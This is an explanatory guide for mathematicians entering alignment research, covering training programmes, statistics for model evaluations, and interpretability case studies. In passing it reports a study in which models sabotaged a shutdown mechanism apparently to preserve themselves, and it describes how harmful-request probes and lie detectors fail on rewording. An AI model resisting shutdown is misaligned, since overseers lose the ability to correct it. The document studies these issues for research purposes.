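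Each resident was meant to finish with a research proposal, which Iliad would help them submit to funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. Six weeks is short for a research project but reasonable for finding out whether one is worth funding. *Announcing*, Iliad's post introducing the two successor programmes, says the longer Fellowship should give people time to produce substantial research.

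The first Fellowship ran from June to August 2026, in collaboration with PrincInt. The second ended on 4 December and paid $6,000 a month for travel and housing. Iliad (2026) added cohorts starting in October, November and December, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, arguing that little time remains before AI becomes much more powerful. This is fast growth for a programme whose first cohort finished only in August, so the lack of outcome data matters more.

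Iliad says it wants fellows who are the sort of people who would do a doctorate, but it doesn't require the degree. The AI-generated summary on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board says that fellows must be doctoral students or postdocs, but it is less reliable than Iliad's own description. In practice, it is hard to get in without either substantial mathematical research experience or doing well in the Intensive.

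### The Fields Institute

People who want to stay in a university can take *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich at the Fields Institute in Toronto. It has three hours of lectures a week, in person and online, from 14 September to 9 December 2026. The course has up to 60 places and is free to students at the institute's sponsoring and affiliated universities. Others pay 500 Canadian dollars.

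The course has no formal prerequisites and lists Iliad's curriculum first among its suggested readings. It covers subjects that the Intensive treats only briefly, such as attacks on language models and the game theory of interacting AI agents. Students are graded on a final project, which should ideally make a new contribution to the field. No week is set aside for programming, so anyone whose project involves an experiment has to learn the programming elsewhere.

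The institute and PrincInt also advertised joint two-year postdocs paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, with an application deadline of 31 January 2026. The research topics included data attribution (identifying which training examples caused a given behaviour) and the geometry of the loss function. Two years is much longer than any of the fellowships and long enough for a theorist to learn to run experiments properly.

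Two more places suit graduates of a course like the Intensive. MATS looks for "deep mathematical maturity" in applicants to its theory track. Jacob Tsimerman's institute, MAISI, plans to teach newcomers the existing theory quickly, Be Giant reports.

### Theory first or engineering first

The coding hours below are rough estimates from the two timetables, since neither course publishes a figure.

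| | Iliad Intensive | ARENA |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | About 130 | About 150 |
| Hours of coding | 10 to 20 | 100 to 130 |
| Needed beforehand | Linear algebra, probability, some information theory and theoretical computer science, basic deep learning | Good Python and some linear algebra |
| Built by the end | Solved problem sets, a small network, an attention step | GPT-2, a reinforcement learning agent, an evaluation, a one-week project |
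| Likely next step | Iliad Fellowship or another theory programme | Empirical research programme or engineering job |

The best reason to start with theory is that it helps people find a problem. In one month, a mathematician sees about 20 research areas and may recognise their own subject in one of them, as an algebraic geometer probably would on the day about singular learning theory. An engineering course offers fewer such chances. Coding agents have also made it easier to put off programming. When someone asked whether a physics degree with some proof-based mathematics was enough for Iliad's programmes, the reply was yes, with a joke that "Claude can fill in the rest". The joke was about gaps in mathematics, but many people now think AI can fill gaps in programming too.

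However, mathematicians are already good at learning theory from notes, and Iliad's notes are free and come with solutions. Debugging is harder to learn alone. The participant who reviewed a similar hands-on bootcamp in *CAMBRIA's 1st edition* usually prefers asking a language model to asking a teaching assistant, but found the bootcamp's assistants much better than those at top universities. If someone can spend only one month away from home, it makes sense to spend it on debugging, the skill they are least able to teach themselves. Theory about why networks generalise is also easier to assess after training a few networks.

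Most mathematicians who want to do empirical alignment research should therefore learn engineering first, especially graduate students who have a rough idea of the experiments they want to run but write Python slowly. The Intensive is a better start for a postdoc with a strong research record who doesn't yet know which alignment problem to work on, or for someone who is fairly sure they want to be a theorist and needs to be able to talk to experimentalists.

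A mathematician may get into only the Intensive. In that case they should take the place, but they should write a training loop and a small transformer before it starts. After the course, and before applying for a fellowship, they could spend a couple of weeks testing one of its theorems on a network small enough to train on a laptop.

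## Turning a conjecture into an experiment

A conjecture such as "training on honest answers makes a language model more truthful" needs a specific model, a set of questions and an expected size of improvement before it can be tested. Without these, almost any result would fit it. The usual order is to state the claim, say what would count against it, choose a measure and baselines, run the smallest version, read the raw outputs, repeat over seeds and data sets, run ablations, and report the uncertainty. Nobody has counted how often mathematicians go wrong at each step, but people trained in proof easily make the mistakes described in this section.

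In the running example, which is invented, two researchers have 500 questions, each paired with an answer that corrects a popular misconception. They plan to fine-tune a model on these pairs (train it a little further) and see whether it answers new questions more truthfully.

### The claim, and what would count against it

The written claim is that fine-tuning this model on these 500 pairs raises the share of truthful answers to new questions about misconceptions by at least 5 percentage points. A mathematician will want to replace "this model" with "any model", because a general theorem is more valuable and sometimes easier to prove. But testing a claim about any model requires running the experiment on a sample of models, and each further generalization adds something else to sample.

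The claim also has to match the kind of evidence the experiment can produce. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. Behavioural evidence would show that a model gives fewer false answers on certain prompts. Functional evidence would show a downstream effect, such as users ending up with fewer false beliefs. Causal evidence would show why the model changed, perhaps because training strengthened something inside the network that represents truth. The 500-pair experiment can produce only behavioural evidence, so the researchers should claim only a change in behaviour.

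Mathematicians rarely have to decide in advance what would refute a universal statement, because one counterexample is enough. A single answer cannot refute a claim about rates, so the researchers write down in advance three results that would each refute theirs: a large run puts the gain clearly below 5 points, fine-tuning on unrelated text produces the same gain, or the gain comes only from the model saying "I don't know" more often.

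These alternatives are much harder to think of after seeing an exciting result. Gupta and colleagues describe a study in which models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, apparently to preserve themselves. Researchers later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task.

### Choosing the measure

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never says anything false, so it scores 100% if researchers count those answers as truthful. Mathematicians are good at finding degenerate cases like this one, which is easy to fix by counting an answer only if it is both true and responsive to the question.

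They are more likely to stop once the definition is right. In practice, another language model usually judges the answers, and its verdicts are what the experiment measures. Suppose 56% of answers are truthful both before and after fine-tuning, so the intervention does nothing. The judge accepts 90% of truthful answers throughout. It accepts 10% of false answers before fine-tuning and 28% afterwards, because the new false answers sound more careful. The measured rates are

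0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.10 ≈ 55% before, and 0.56 × 0.90 + 0.44 × 0.28 ≈ 63% after.

The judge's mistakes have produced a gain of 8 points by themselves, and more prompts would only make the researchers surer of it.

Differences between judges can be larger than that. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different judges and cut-off rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls statistical tests on raw judge scores the most dangerous of the common choices, and gives methods that use some human labels to correct for the judge's bias. At a minimum, the researchers should label 50 random answers from each condition themselves, without knowing which condition they came from.

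### Choosing the baselines

Newcomers from mathematics often forget to check whether a simpler method would produce the same number, because a theorem doesn't need that comparison to be true. Here the comparisons are the original model with one added instruction, "Don't repeat popular myths", and the original model fine-tuned on 500 unrelated pairs. If the instruction alone gets the model to 63%, there isn't much reason to fine-tune.

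The unrelated pairs matter because any fine-tuning can disturb a model. Researchers have found that training a model on narrow, harmful data sometimes makes it misbehave on many other topics. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless data instead. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on scatological text, 4.5% did. A rate of 6% after training on harmful data is therefore very weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment.

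The measuring procedure also needs its own baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model. If the procedure finds a difference between them, it is faulty. A positive control checks whether the procedure misses real differences. The researchers could tell the model to repeat myths, and if the score doesn't drop, they shouldn't trust the procedure to detect anything subtler.

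### The cheapest version

At this point, a mathematician is tempted to prove a lemma that doesn't answer the researchers' question. Suppose the probability of a truthful answer to a question with feature vector x is 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). A gradient step on a truthful answer to x adds a positive multiple of x to w, so it raises the probability of a truthful answer to x′ exactly when x·x′ > 0. The lemma is correct and takes ten minutes to prove, but the researchers wanted to know whether the feature vectors of questions about different misconceptions have positive inner products in a real network.

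*Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)* describes how its author lost months to this kind of delay. He spent a month on tree-shaped networks for language without trying them on a toy task. He then joined a project that relied on published methods for Bayesian neural networks, and the project failed after several months. An engineer later found that many of those methods didn't work on toy distributions in four dimensions. The post does count theorem-proving as contact with reality if the formalism is detailed enough to support new and non-trivial theorems, a standard the logistic lemma probably doesn't meet.

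The quickest version of this experiment takes about an hour. The researchers put ten of the honest pairs into the prompt instead of fine-tuning, ask 20 new questions and read the answers. If those look promising, they fine-tune once and run a pilot. They give 200 prompts to the original model and 200 different ones to the new model, because independent samples make the formula simple. The original model answers 56% of its prompts truthfully, and the new model answers 64%.

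For two independent groups of n prompts, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n) = √(0.56 × 0.44/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.9, which runs from about −1.6 to 17.6 points. So the pilot is compatible with no effect at all and with one twice as large as the researchers saw.

A mathematician may distrust the normal approximation and use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every n. It gives a half-width of √((ln 40)/200), or 13.6 points, compared with 9.6 from the approximation. Since precision grows with the square root of n, this widens the interval as much as throwing away half the prompts would. With 200 prompts and rates near 60%, the approximation is already good.

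The researchers should have worked out the number of prompts beforehand. To have a probability of 80% of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ² = 7.84 × 0.4768/0.08² ≈ 584.

Here 1.96 is the usual two-sided cut-off and 0.84 is the point below which a standard normal variable falls 80% of the time. With 200 prompts per group, the probability of detecting an 8-point effect is about 37%. The observed difference must exceed about 9.6 points to count as significant, so every significant result would overstate the effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, warns that this inflation occurs whenever people report only their significant findings.

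The next run should be planned around the claimed 5-point rise rather than the 8 points seen in the pilot. Detecting a rise from 56% to 61% takes about 1,520 prompts per group.

### Reading the outputs

Before paying for a larger run, the researchers should read at least 50 randomly chosen answers from each model to see what the average score is summarizing. They may find that the new model corrects the wrong misconception, or that a third of the questions have no settled answer. Mathematicians tend to skip this step because examples can't prove a general claim.

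Published data sets have such problems too. DeceptionBench, a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, reported 97.1% agreement between human raters and its automated judge. But Gupta and colleagues read its scenarios and found that 18% lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

### Using the same prompts twice

The pilot gave each model different prompts, which was wasteful. If both models answer the same 200 prompts, the comparison depends only on those where the models differ. The totals below are still 56% and 64%.

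| | Truthful after | Not truthful after |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful before | 104 | 8 |
| Not truthful before | 24 | 64 |

Let b = 24 be the number of prompts gained and c = 8 the number lost. The difference is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = (1/n)√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) = √30.72/200 ≈ 0.028.

The interval now runs from 2.6 to 13.4 points and excludes zero. Detecting an 8-point effect with 80% power takes about 188 prompts, each answered by both models, compared with 584 per model in the unpaired design. An exact test is also possible. If fine-tuning made no difference, each of the 32 changed prompts would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur only 0.7% of the time.

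Pairing reduces the standard error because the two models' scores are correlated: questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If the scores were independent, the models' results would differ on about 97 prompts instead of 32, and the standard error would be back at 4.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing whenever two models can answer the same questions.

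A model can also answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. Prediction noise was usually larger in the comparisons studied, and averaging several answers per question reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

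Mathematicians may prefer to remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Miller advises against this. For example, if a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions on a true-or-false test, those chances have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, each chance becomes 0 or 1 and the variance rises to 1/4, which averaging repeated answers to each question cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the model under study.

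### More seeds and more data sets

The paired interval describes only one fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, so another seed would have produced a different model with a different gain. A mathematician can easily mistake one confirming run for conclusive evidence, because a construction that works once in a proof works every time.

Suppose the true gain varies between seeds with standard deviation τ. With S training runs and n shared prompts, the variance of the average gain is

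τ²/S + ω²/n + σ²/(Sn),

where ω² measures how much the gain varies from prompt to prompt and σ² measures the randomness of individual answers. As n grows, the last two terms vanish but τ²/S doesn't. The table assumes that τ is 4 points and takes the rest from the paired example, in which ω² + σ² = 0.1536.

| Training runs | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
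| 1 | 20,000 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.2 to 3.3 |

Five runs on 200 prompts produce as many answers as one run on 1,000 but are clearly more informative. How much more depends on how the 0.1536 divides between ω² and σ². More prompts can't replace more seeds because, as Wang points out, one training seed affects all the answers together, while the random numbers used to generate answers act separately on each question. Seeds don't always matter much, though. When Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed, he found more significant differences than chance would produce on one benchmark and fewer on another. If the intervention were only a new instruction in the prompt, there would be no training seed to vary.

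Suppose five runs on the same prompts give gains of 8, 3, 11, 6 and 2 points. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3.7, so the standard error is 1.6. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval is 1.4 to 10.6 points. Fine-tuning probably helps on these prompts, but the researchers still don't know whether it helps by at least 5 points. They also need a second set of questions, preferably by a different writer, because the model may have learned to respond to the first writer's phrasing of myths.

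Rewording old questions is a poor substitute for writing new ones. If the 200 prompts are 50 questions in four wordings each, and scores on different wordings have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent prompts. The 200 prompts are therefore about as informative as 80 independent ones. When Miller corrected for related questions in a real reading test, the standard error tripled. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 analysis by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

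### Taking the intervention apart

Mathematicians tend to assume that a method works for the reason that led them to try it. They can test this assumption with an ablation. For example, if 100 of the 500 training answers end with "nobody knows for certain", they can replace those with ordinary answers and retrain. If the gain disappears, the model learned caution rather than facts.

An ablation can't be read as a test of whether a theorem needs a hypothesis when two parts can do the same job. Suppose either the cautious answers or the detailed explanations would be enough to produce the gain. Removing either one alone leaves the gain intact, which makes both look useless, so the researchers also have to remove both at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such redundancy is common inside neural networks, where other components often compensate when researchers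 disable one.

The method used to disable, or ablate, a component also matters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) re-examined the sentence-completion task with "Mary" and "John" that ARENA students study in GPT-2. It combined seven ablation methods with different search objectives, metrics, thresholds, prompts and seeds, for a total of 18,480 analyses. The claim about which parts of the network perform the task had a flip rate of 0.73, and still 0.57 when the claim ignored the number of parts. The study covers one small model and one task, but interpretability researchers have studied that task more than almost any other. A new ablation result should hold under at least two ablation methods before anyone builds on it.

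### Reporting the uncertainty

The write-up should give the difference, its interval, the numbers of prompts and training runs, and every condition the researchers tried. Mathematicians are used to statements that are either proved or not, so they may read p > 0.05 as "no effect". The unpaired pilot had p ≈ 0.10 and an interval reaching 17.6 points, which is hardly evidence of no effect. To argue that an effect is negligible, the researchers have to define "negligible" in advance, perhaps as within 3 points either way, and then show that the interval fits inside those bounds.

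Unreported attempts are a more serious problem. If the researchers try 20 useless interventions and test each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every comparison between models, including those the researchers might prefer to leave out, but no library can correct for attempts they never recorded.

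### A probe that learned the wording

The same procedure applies to interpretability, where misleading results can look even more convincing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined probes that detect harmful requests. They fitted a classifier to the last layer's activations on public sets of harmful and harmless prompts. It classified over 98% of held-out prompts correctly in nearly every test.

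Wang, Wei and colleagues next tried a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, whereas a mathematician might have started studying the geometry of the direction that represents harm. The classifier used no information from the network, yet it usually scored above 95%. This shows that a high score on this data is no evidence that the probe detects anything deeper than wording. It doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording, since two classifiers can be right for different reasons.

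Their next controls separated harm from wording. They had a language model rewrite each harmful prompt as a harmless one with the same grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then paraphrase the harmless versions. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one set of harmful prompts.

| Test prompts | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 99.5% |
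| Harmless rewrites with the same grammar | 20.6% |
| Paraphrases of the harmless rewrites | 96.0% |

The probe classified about four in five of the harmless rewrites as harmful, and rephrasing alone removed nearly all of those errors. Probes also flagged between 40% and 80% of a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. When Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a probe for the same Llama model on a different set of harmful prompts, it detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in a third set.

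Probes for false answers have a similar weakness. In the project described at the start, accuracy fell from 94% to 68% once the prompt no longer told the model to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in published detectors. Models answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

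At first, every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one with the assistant prompt, so a probe that recognised the prompt would have scored perfectly. Von Klinski and colleagues then put both answers after the same character prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, though two barely changed. Reversing the first probe's verdicts would give 0.67, so a score of 0.33 doesn't mean the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point and recommends both testing one fixed probe across all conditions and refitting it in each.

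Von Klinski and colleagues also trained their own probe on data including correct answers that broke an instruction and incorrect answers that followed one. It scored 0.98 in both settings. They expect to find more confounders, because an older probe on another model passed all three of their tests for specific confounders and still scored 0.17 when the prompts matched.

A network with random weights provides a further control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's AI example, a probe on a randomly initialised network predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, because random layers preserve some information about the words. If a probe on the trained network beats the same probe on each of 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21,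 or just under 0.05. This result shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, the researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

### Where proof habits help and where they hurt

A mathematician could have found the flaw in the lie-detector tests without running anything. In that data, the answer is false exactly when the prompt describes a character, so no score can distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other. The control is a counterexample, an input where only one of the two is true. Mathematicians spend years looking for counterexamples to lemmas, so they should be good at designing controls.

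Checking assumptions and arithmetic is just as useful. Miller illustrates pairing with two models whose scores each have variance 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5. The November 2024 version of his paper gives the variance of the difference as 1/9 and concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The correct variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. His formula is right, and the error doesn't lead to too few questions, but anyone who copied the example would write a third more than they need.

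The same habits hurt when they delay the first run. Exact definitions are useful, but the researchers in the example learned which definition of "truthful" they needed only by reading answers. Mathematicians can also go wrong by demanding confirmatory standards from the start, such as a power calculation before an afternoon of trying prompts. Gupta and colleagues accept exploratory studies that don't meet those standards, provided researchers label them as exploratory in the write-up, and they think that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring a model more closely.

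A reasonable compromise is to spend one day on the lemma before the pilot and write down what it predicts. The logistic lemma, for example, suggests that the gain should be largest on questions whose activations have large inner products with those of the training questions. The researchers can check this on the 200 prompts they already have. If the prediction fails, they will know which assumption to drop before they spend a month on the theorem.

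## Applying mathematics to trained networks: two worked cases

Since 2023, two lines of research have used a lot more mathematics than a lemma that takes a day to prove. In one, researchers worked out how small networks multiply elements of a finite group, and disagreed about the answer for over a year. In the other, researchers developed a way to estimate the learning coefficient of real networks, a quantity that algebraic geometers can rarely compute exactly.

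### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs (a, b) and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

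The network had learned to add by rotating. It turns the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113 for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. Adding the angles adds the inputs, and since a full turn changes nothing, the sum is modulo 113. The network then scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies.

The scores are easy to work out by hand modulo 5, with k = 1 and k = 2. If c is the right answer, both cosines are cos 0 = 1 and the score is 2. If c is wrong by 1 in either direction, the score is cos 72° + cos 144° ≈ 0.309 − 0.809 = −0.5. If c is wrong by 2, the same two cosines appear in the opposite order, so the score is again −0.5.

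This network used five of the 56 different frequencies modulo 113: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because 113 is prime, a single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. The real network weights them somewhat unequally.

Nanda and colleagues found that cosines at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. They also tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation method formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed the answers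 the network had memorised.

The mathematics here is a Fourier transform on the integers modulo 113, and later work has reused it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) builds the known solution into a network's design, aiming to skip the memorising phase. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition by a method that doesn't use these identities.

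### Two explanations of the same networks

The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The product ab means doing b first and then a. The order matters, so rotations of a circle can't represent this product, because they give the same result in either order. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalisation that works for any finite group.

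A representation assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). It is irreducible if the matrices have no smaller nonzero subspace that they all preserve. Its character at g is the trace of ρ(g). For the integers modulo 113, sending a to rotation by 2πka/113 gives a representation whose character is twice a cosine, which is the source of the scores in the previous example. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹). That trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, so c = ab gets the highest score.

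The standard representation of S₅, which is irreducible, uses 4 × 4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Its character at a permutation g is the number of objects g leaves in place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4. An answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2, and an answer that places every object differently scores −1.

The evidence looked strong. In a network with one hidden layer, two characters, the standard character and the sign, explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The sign is 1 if a permutation takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The tables that encode a and b contained almost nothing except the two corresponding representations. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer corresponding to ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002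 to 7.55, which is worse than the ln 120 ≈ 4.79 that uniform guessing would give.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They started by plotting histograms of the inputs to individual neurons, and saw that the values fell into a few tight clusters, which matched cosets. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the permutations that leave object 5 in place. Multiplying all its elements by one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as the permutations that send object 2 to place 5. S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so they could try every one on every neuron. They did this for 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, and nearly all the neurons fitted some subgroup.

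One neuron, for example, checks whether ab sends 1 to 5. Since b acts first, it sends 1 to some j, and ab sends 1 to 5 exactly when a sends that j to 5. The objects 1, …, 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the object that a sends to 5 and subtracts the value of the object that b sends 1 to. The result is 0 exactly when ab sends 1 to 5. There are 25 such checks, one for each object and place, and together they determine ab without multiplying matrices.

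Stander and colleagues tested this by changing the networks. If the networks depend on cancellation, reversing the signs on both sides should preserve accuracy, and reversing them on only one side should destroy it. Accuracy stayed at 100% in the first case and fell to 0% in the second. They also replaced the nonlinearity, ReLU, which discards negative values and with them half the information about failed checks. The absolute value keeps that information, and using it reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement that the representation account does not predict.

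A short calculation shows how the earlier evidence could fit the representation account so well. The standard character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects on which ab and c agree, minus 1. Each agreement is a coset that contains both ab and c. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the scores that the representation account predicts, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. The evidence was weakest for the decisive step, the multiplication. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained 39.6% and 37.1% of the variance, while ρ(ab) explained only 11.3%.

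### Proving how accurate a network is

The coset account was incomplete too. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that it specifies which inputs must cancel but not what should happen when they don't. If the values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 were replaced with 4, 3.99, 0, −2, −4, they would still satisfy the account, but the neuron could barely distinguish objects 1 and 2. The representation account had not explained how ReLU neurons could multiply matrices.

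Wu and colleagues found a structure that both accounts had missed. The five values in the coset example are the heights of the five evenly spaced points along a direction in four-dimensional space, and all 25 neurons in the circuit use the same direction. Any finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute can take the place of the five points, and they call such a set a ρ-set. When the neurons share a direction, the score for c depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. If such a circuit gets one pair right, then by symmetry it gets all 14,400 pairs right.

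The ρ-set account also explained a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Across 50 seeds, networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation whose matrices are also 4 × 4. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

After two convincing accounts had failed, Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than more interventions. They wrote a program that takes a network and a proposed explanation and returns an accuracy that the network provably reaches. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, calculates the right answer's lead in that network, and bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 3 and those differences can reduce the lead by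 at most 2, the real network must be right on that pair. If they could reduce it by 4, the program can't count the pair as correct. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, though it may then be weak.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared the accuracy guarantees with the result of trying every pair, which gave 100% and took 2.20 seconds on average. The ρ-set explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks and roughly zero for about half. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, and the researchers couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation account either.

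In many of the networks without a guarantee, the direction varied from neuron to neuron or some of the 25 neurons were missing. Yet every network had the properties that the two earlier papers had reported, so neither paper's measurements would have revealed these problems. Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was false. The results again favored that account, so passing those tests had been only weak support for it.

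A poor guarantee is also weak evidence, because the proof may have used a loose inequality. The method also requires a known right answer for every input and a symmetry that lets one check replace thousands, and language has neither. Checking every input is infeasible, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. So far, these proofs are best seen as a test of whether an explanation of a small network is complete.

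### Measuring how much freedom the parameters have

The local learning coefficient can be applied to networks whose algorithm nobody knows. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast the volume of parameters with at most ε extra loss shrinks as ε goes to zero. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version for the neighbourhood of one trained parameter vector w*. Up to logarithmic factors, doubling ε multiplies the volume of such parameters near w* by 2^λ.

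If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, then λ = d/2, so λ is 1 for the loss x² + y². For x²y⁴, λ is only 1/4 because the loss stays at zero along both axes and rises very slowly near one of them. A network with a low λ is therefore simpler than its parameter count suggests.

Bayesian learning trades this simplicity against loss. With n training examples, the neighbourhood of w* gets a weight of roughly exp(−nL(w*) − λ ln n). For n = 10,000, two solutions get about equal weight if one has a λ lower by 10 and a loss higher by 10 × ln(10,000)/10,000 ≈ 0.009. A change in λ during training may therefore mean that the network has moved to a different kind of solution, even if the loss has barely changed. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, though, and *Patterning* (2026) states that its reasoning assumes the two kinds of learning favour the same solutions.

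Nobody can measure a volume in a million dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the loss at random points near w*:

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)), with β = 1/ln n.

The expectation is over points w with density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2). The γ term keeps the points close to w*. Without it, the loss w² gives a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβ), so E[L(w)] = 1/(2nβ) and λ̂ = 1/2, the correct value. The loss w⁴ gives λ̂ = 1/4.

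To draw the points, a program repeats one step many times:

w ← w − (ε/2)(nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)) + √ε ξ.

ε is now the step size, and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The procedure, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is ordinary training with added noise and a pull towards w*. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of data, so it takes about as much computation as a training step. The program discards the early steps and averages the loss over the rest.

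### Settings that the theory leaves open

According to the theorem behind it, the estimator is correct on average as n goes to infinity, if the points come from the right distribution in a small enough neighbourhood. The theorem gives no rule for choosing γ, the step size, the batch size or the number of steps. Even n becomes a choice when the supply of text is practically unlimited, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) lists it as a setting alongside β and γ.

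The strength of the pull, γ, can change the answer a lot. Suppose that n = 10,000 and one direction is nearly flat, with loss 0.001w². That direction should contribute 0.5, but it contributes about 0.48 if γ = 0.1, 0.34 if γ = 1 and 0.09 if γ = 10. A smaller γ is not always safer, because it can let the sampler move to a different solution. Nobody has a formula for how large the sampled region should be, but *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) says it should be large enough to capture the minimum and too small to include its neighbours.

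Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. Its effect is easy to calculate for the loss w², where the correct estimate is 0.5. The table assumes n = 10,000, γ = 1, exact gradients and 10,000 steps starting at the minimum, with the first half discarded. The estimates are averages over many runs, and single runs can vary a lot.

| Step size | Average estimate | What the loss does |
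|---|---|---|
| 0.00000001 | 0.08 | Still rising at the end |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | Levels off |
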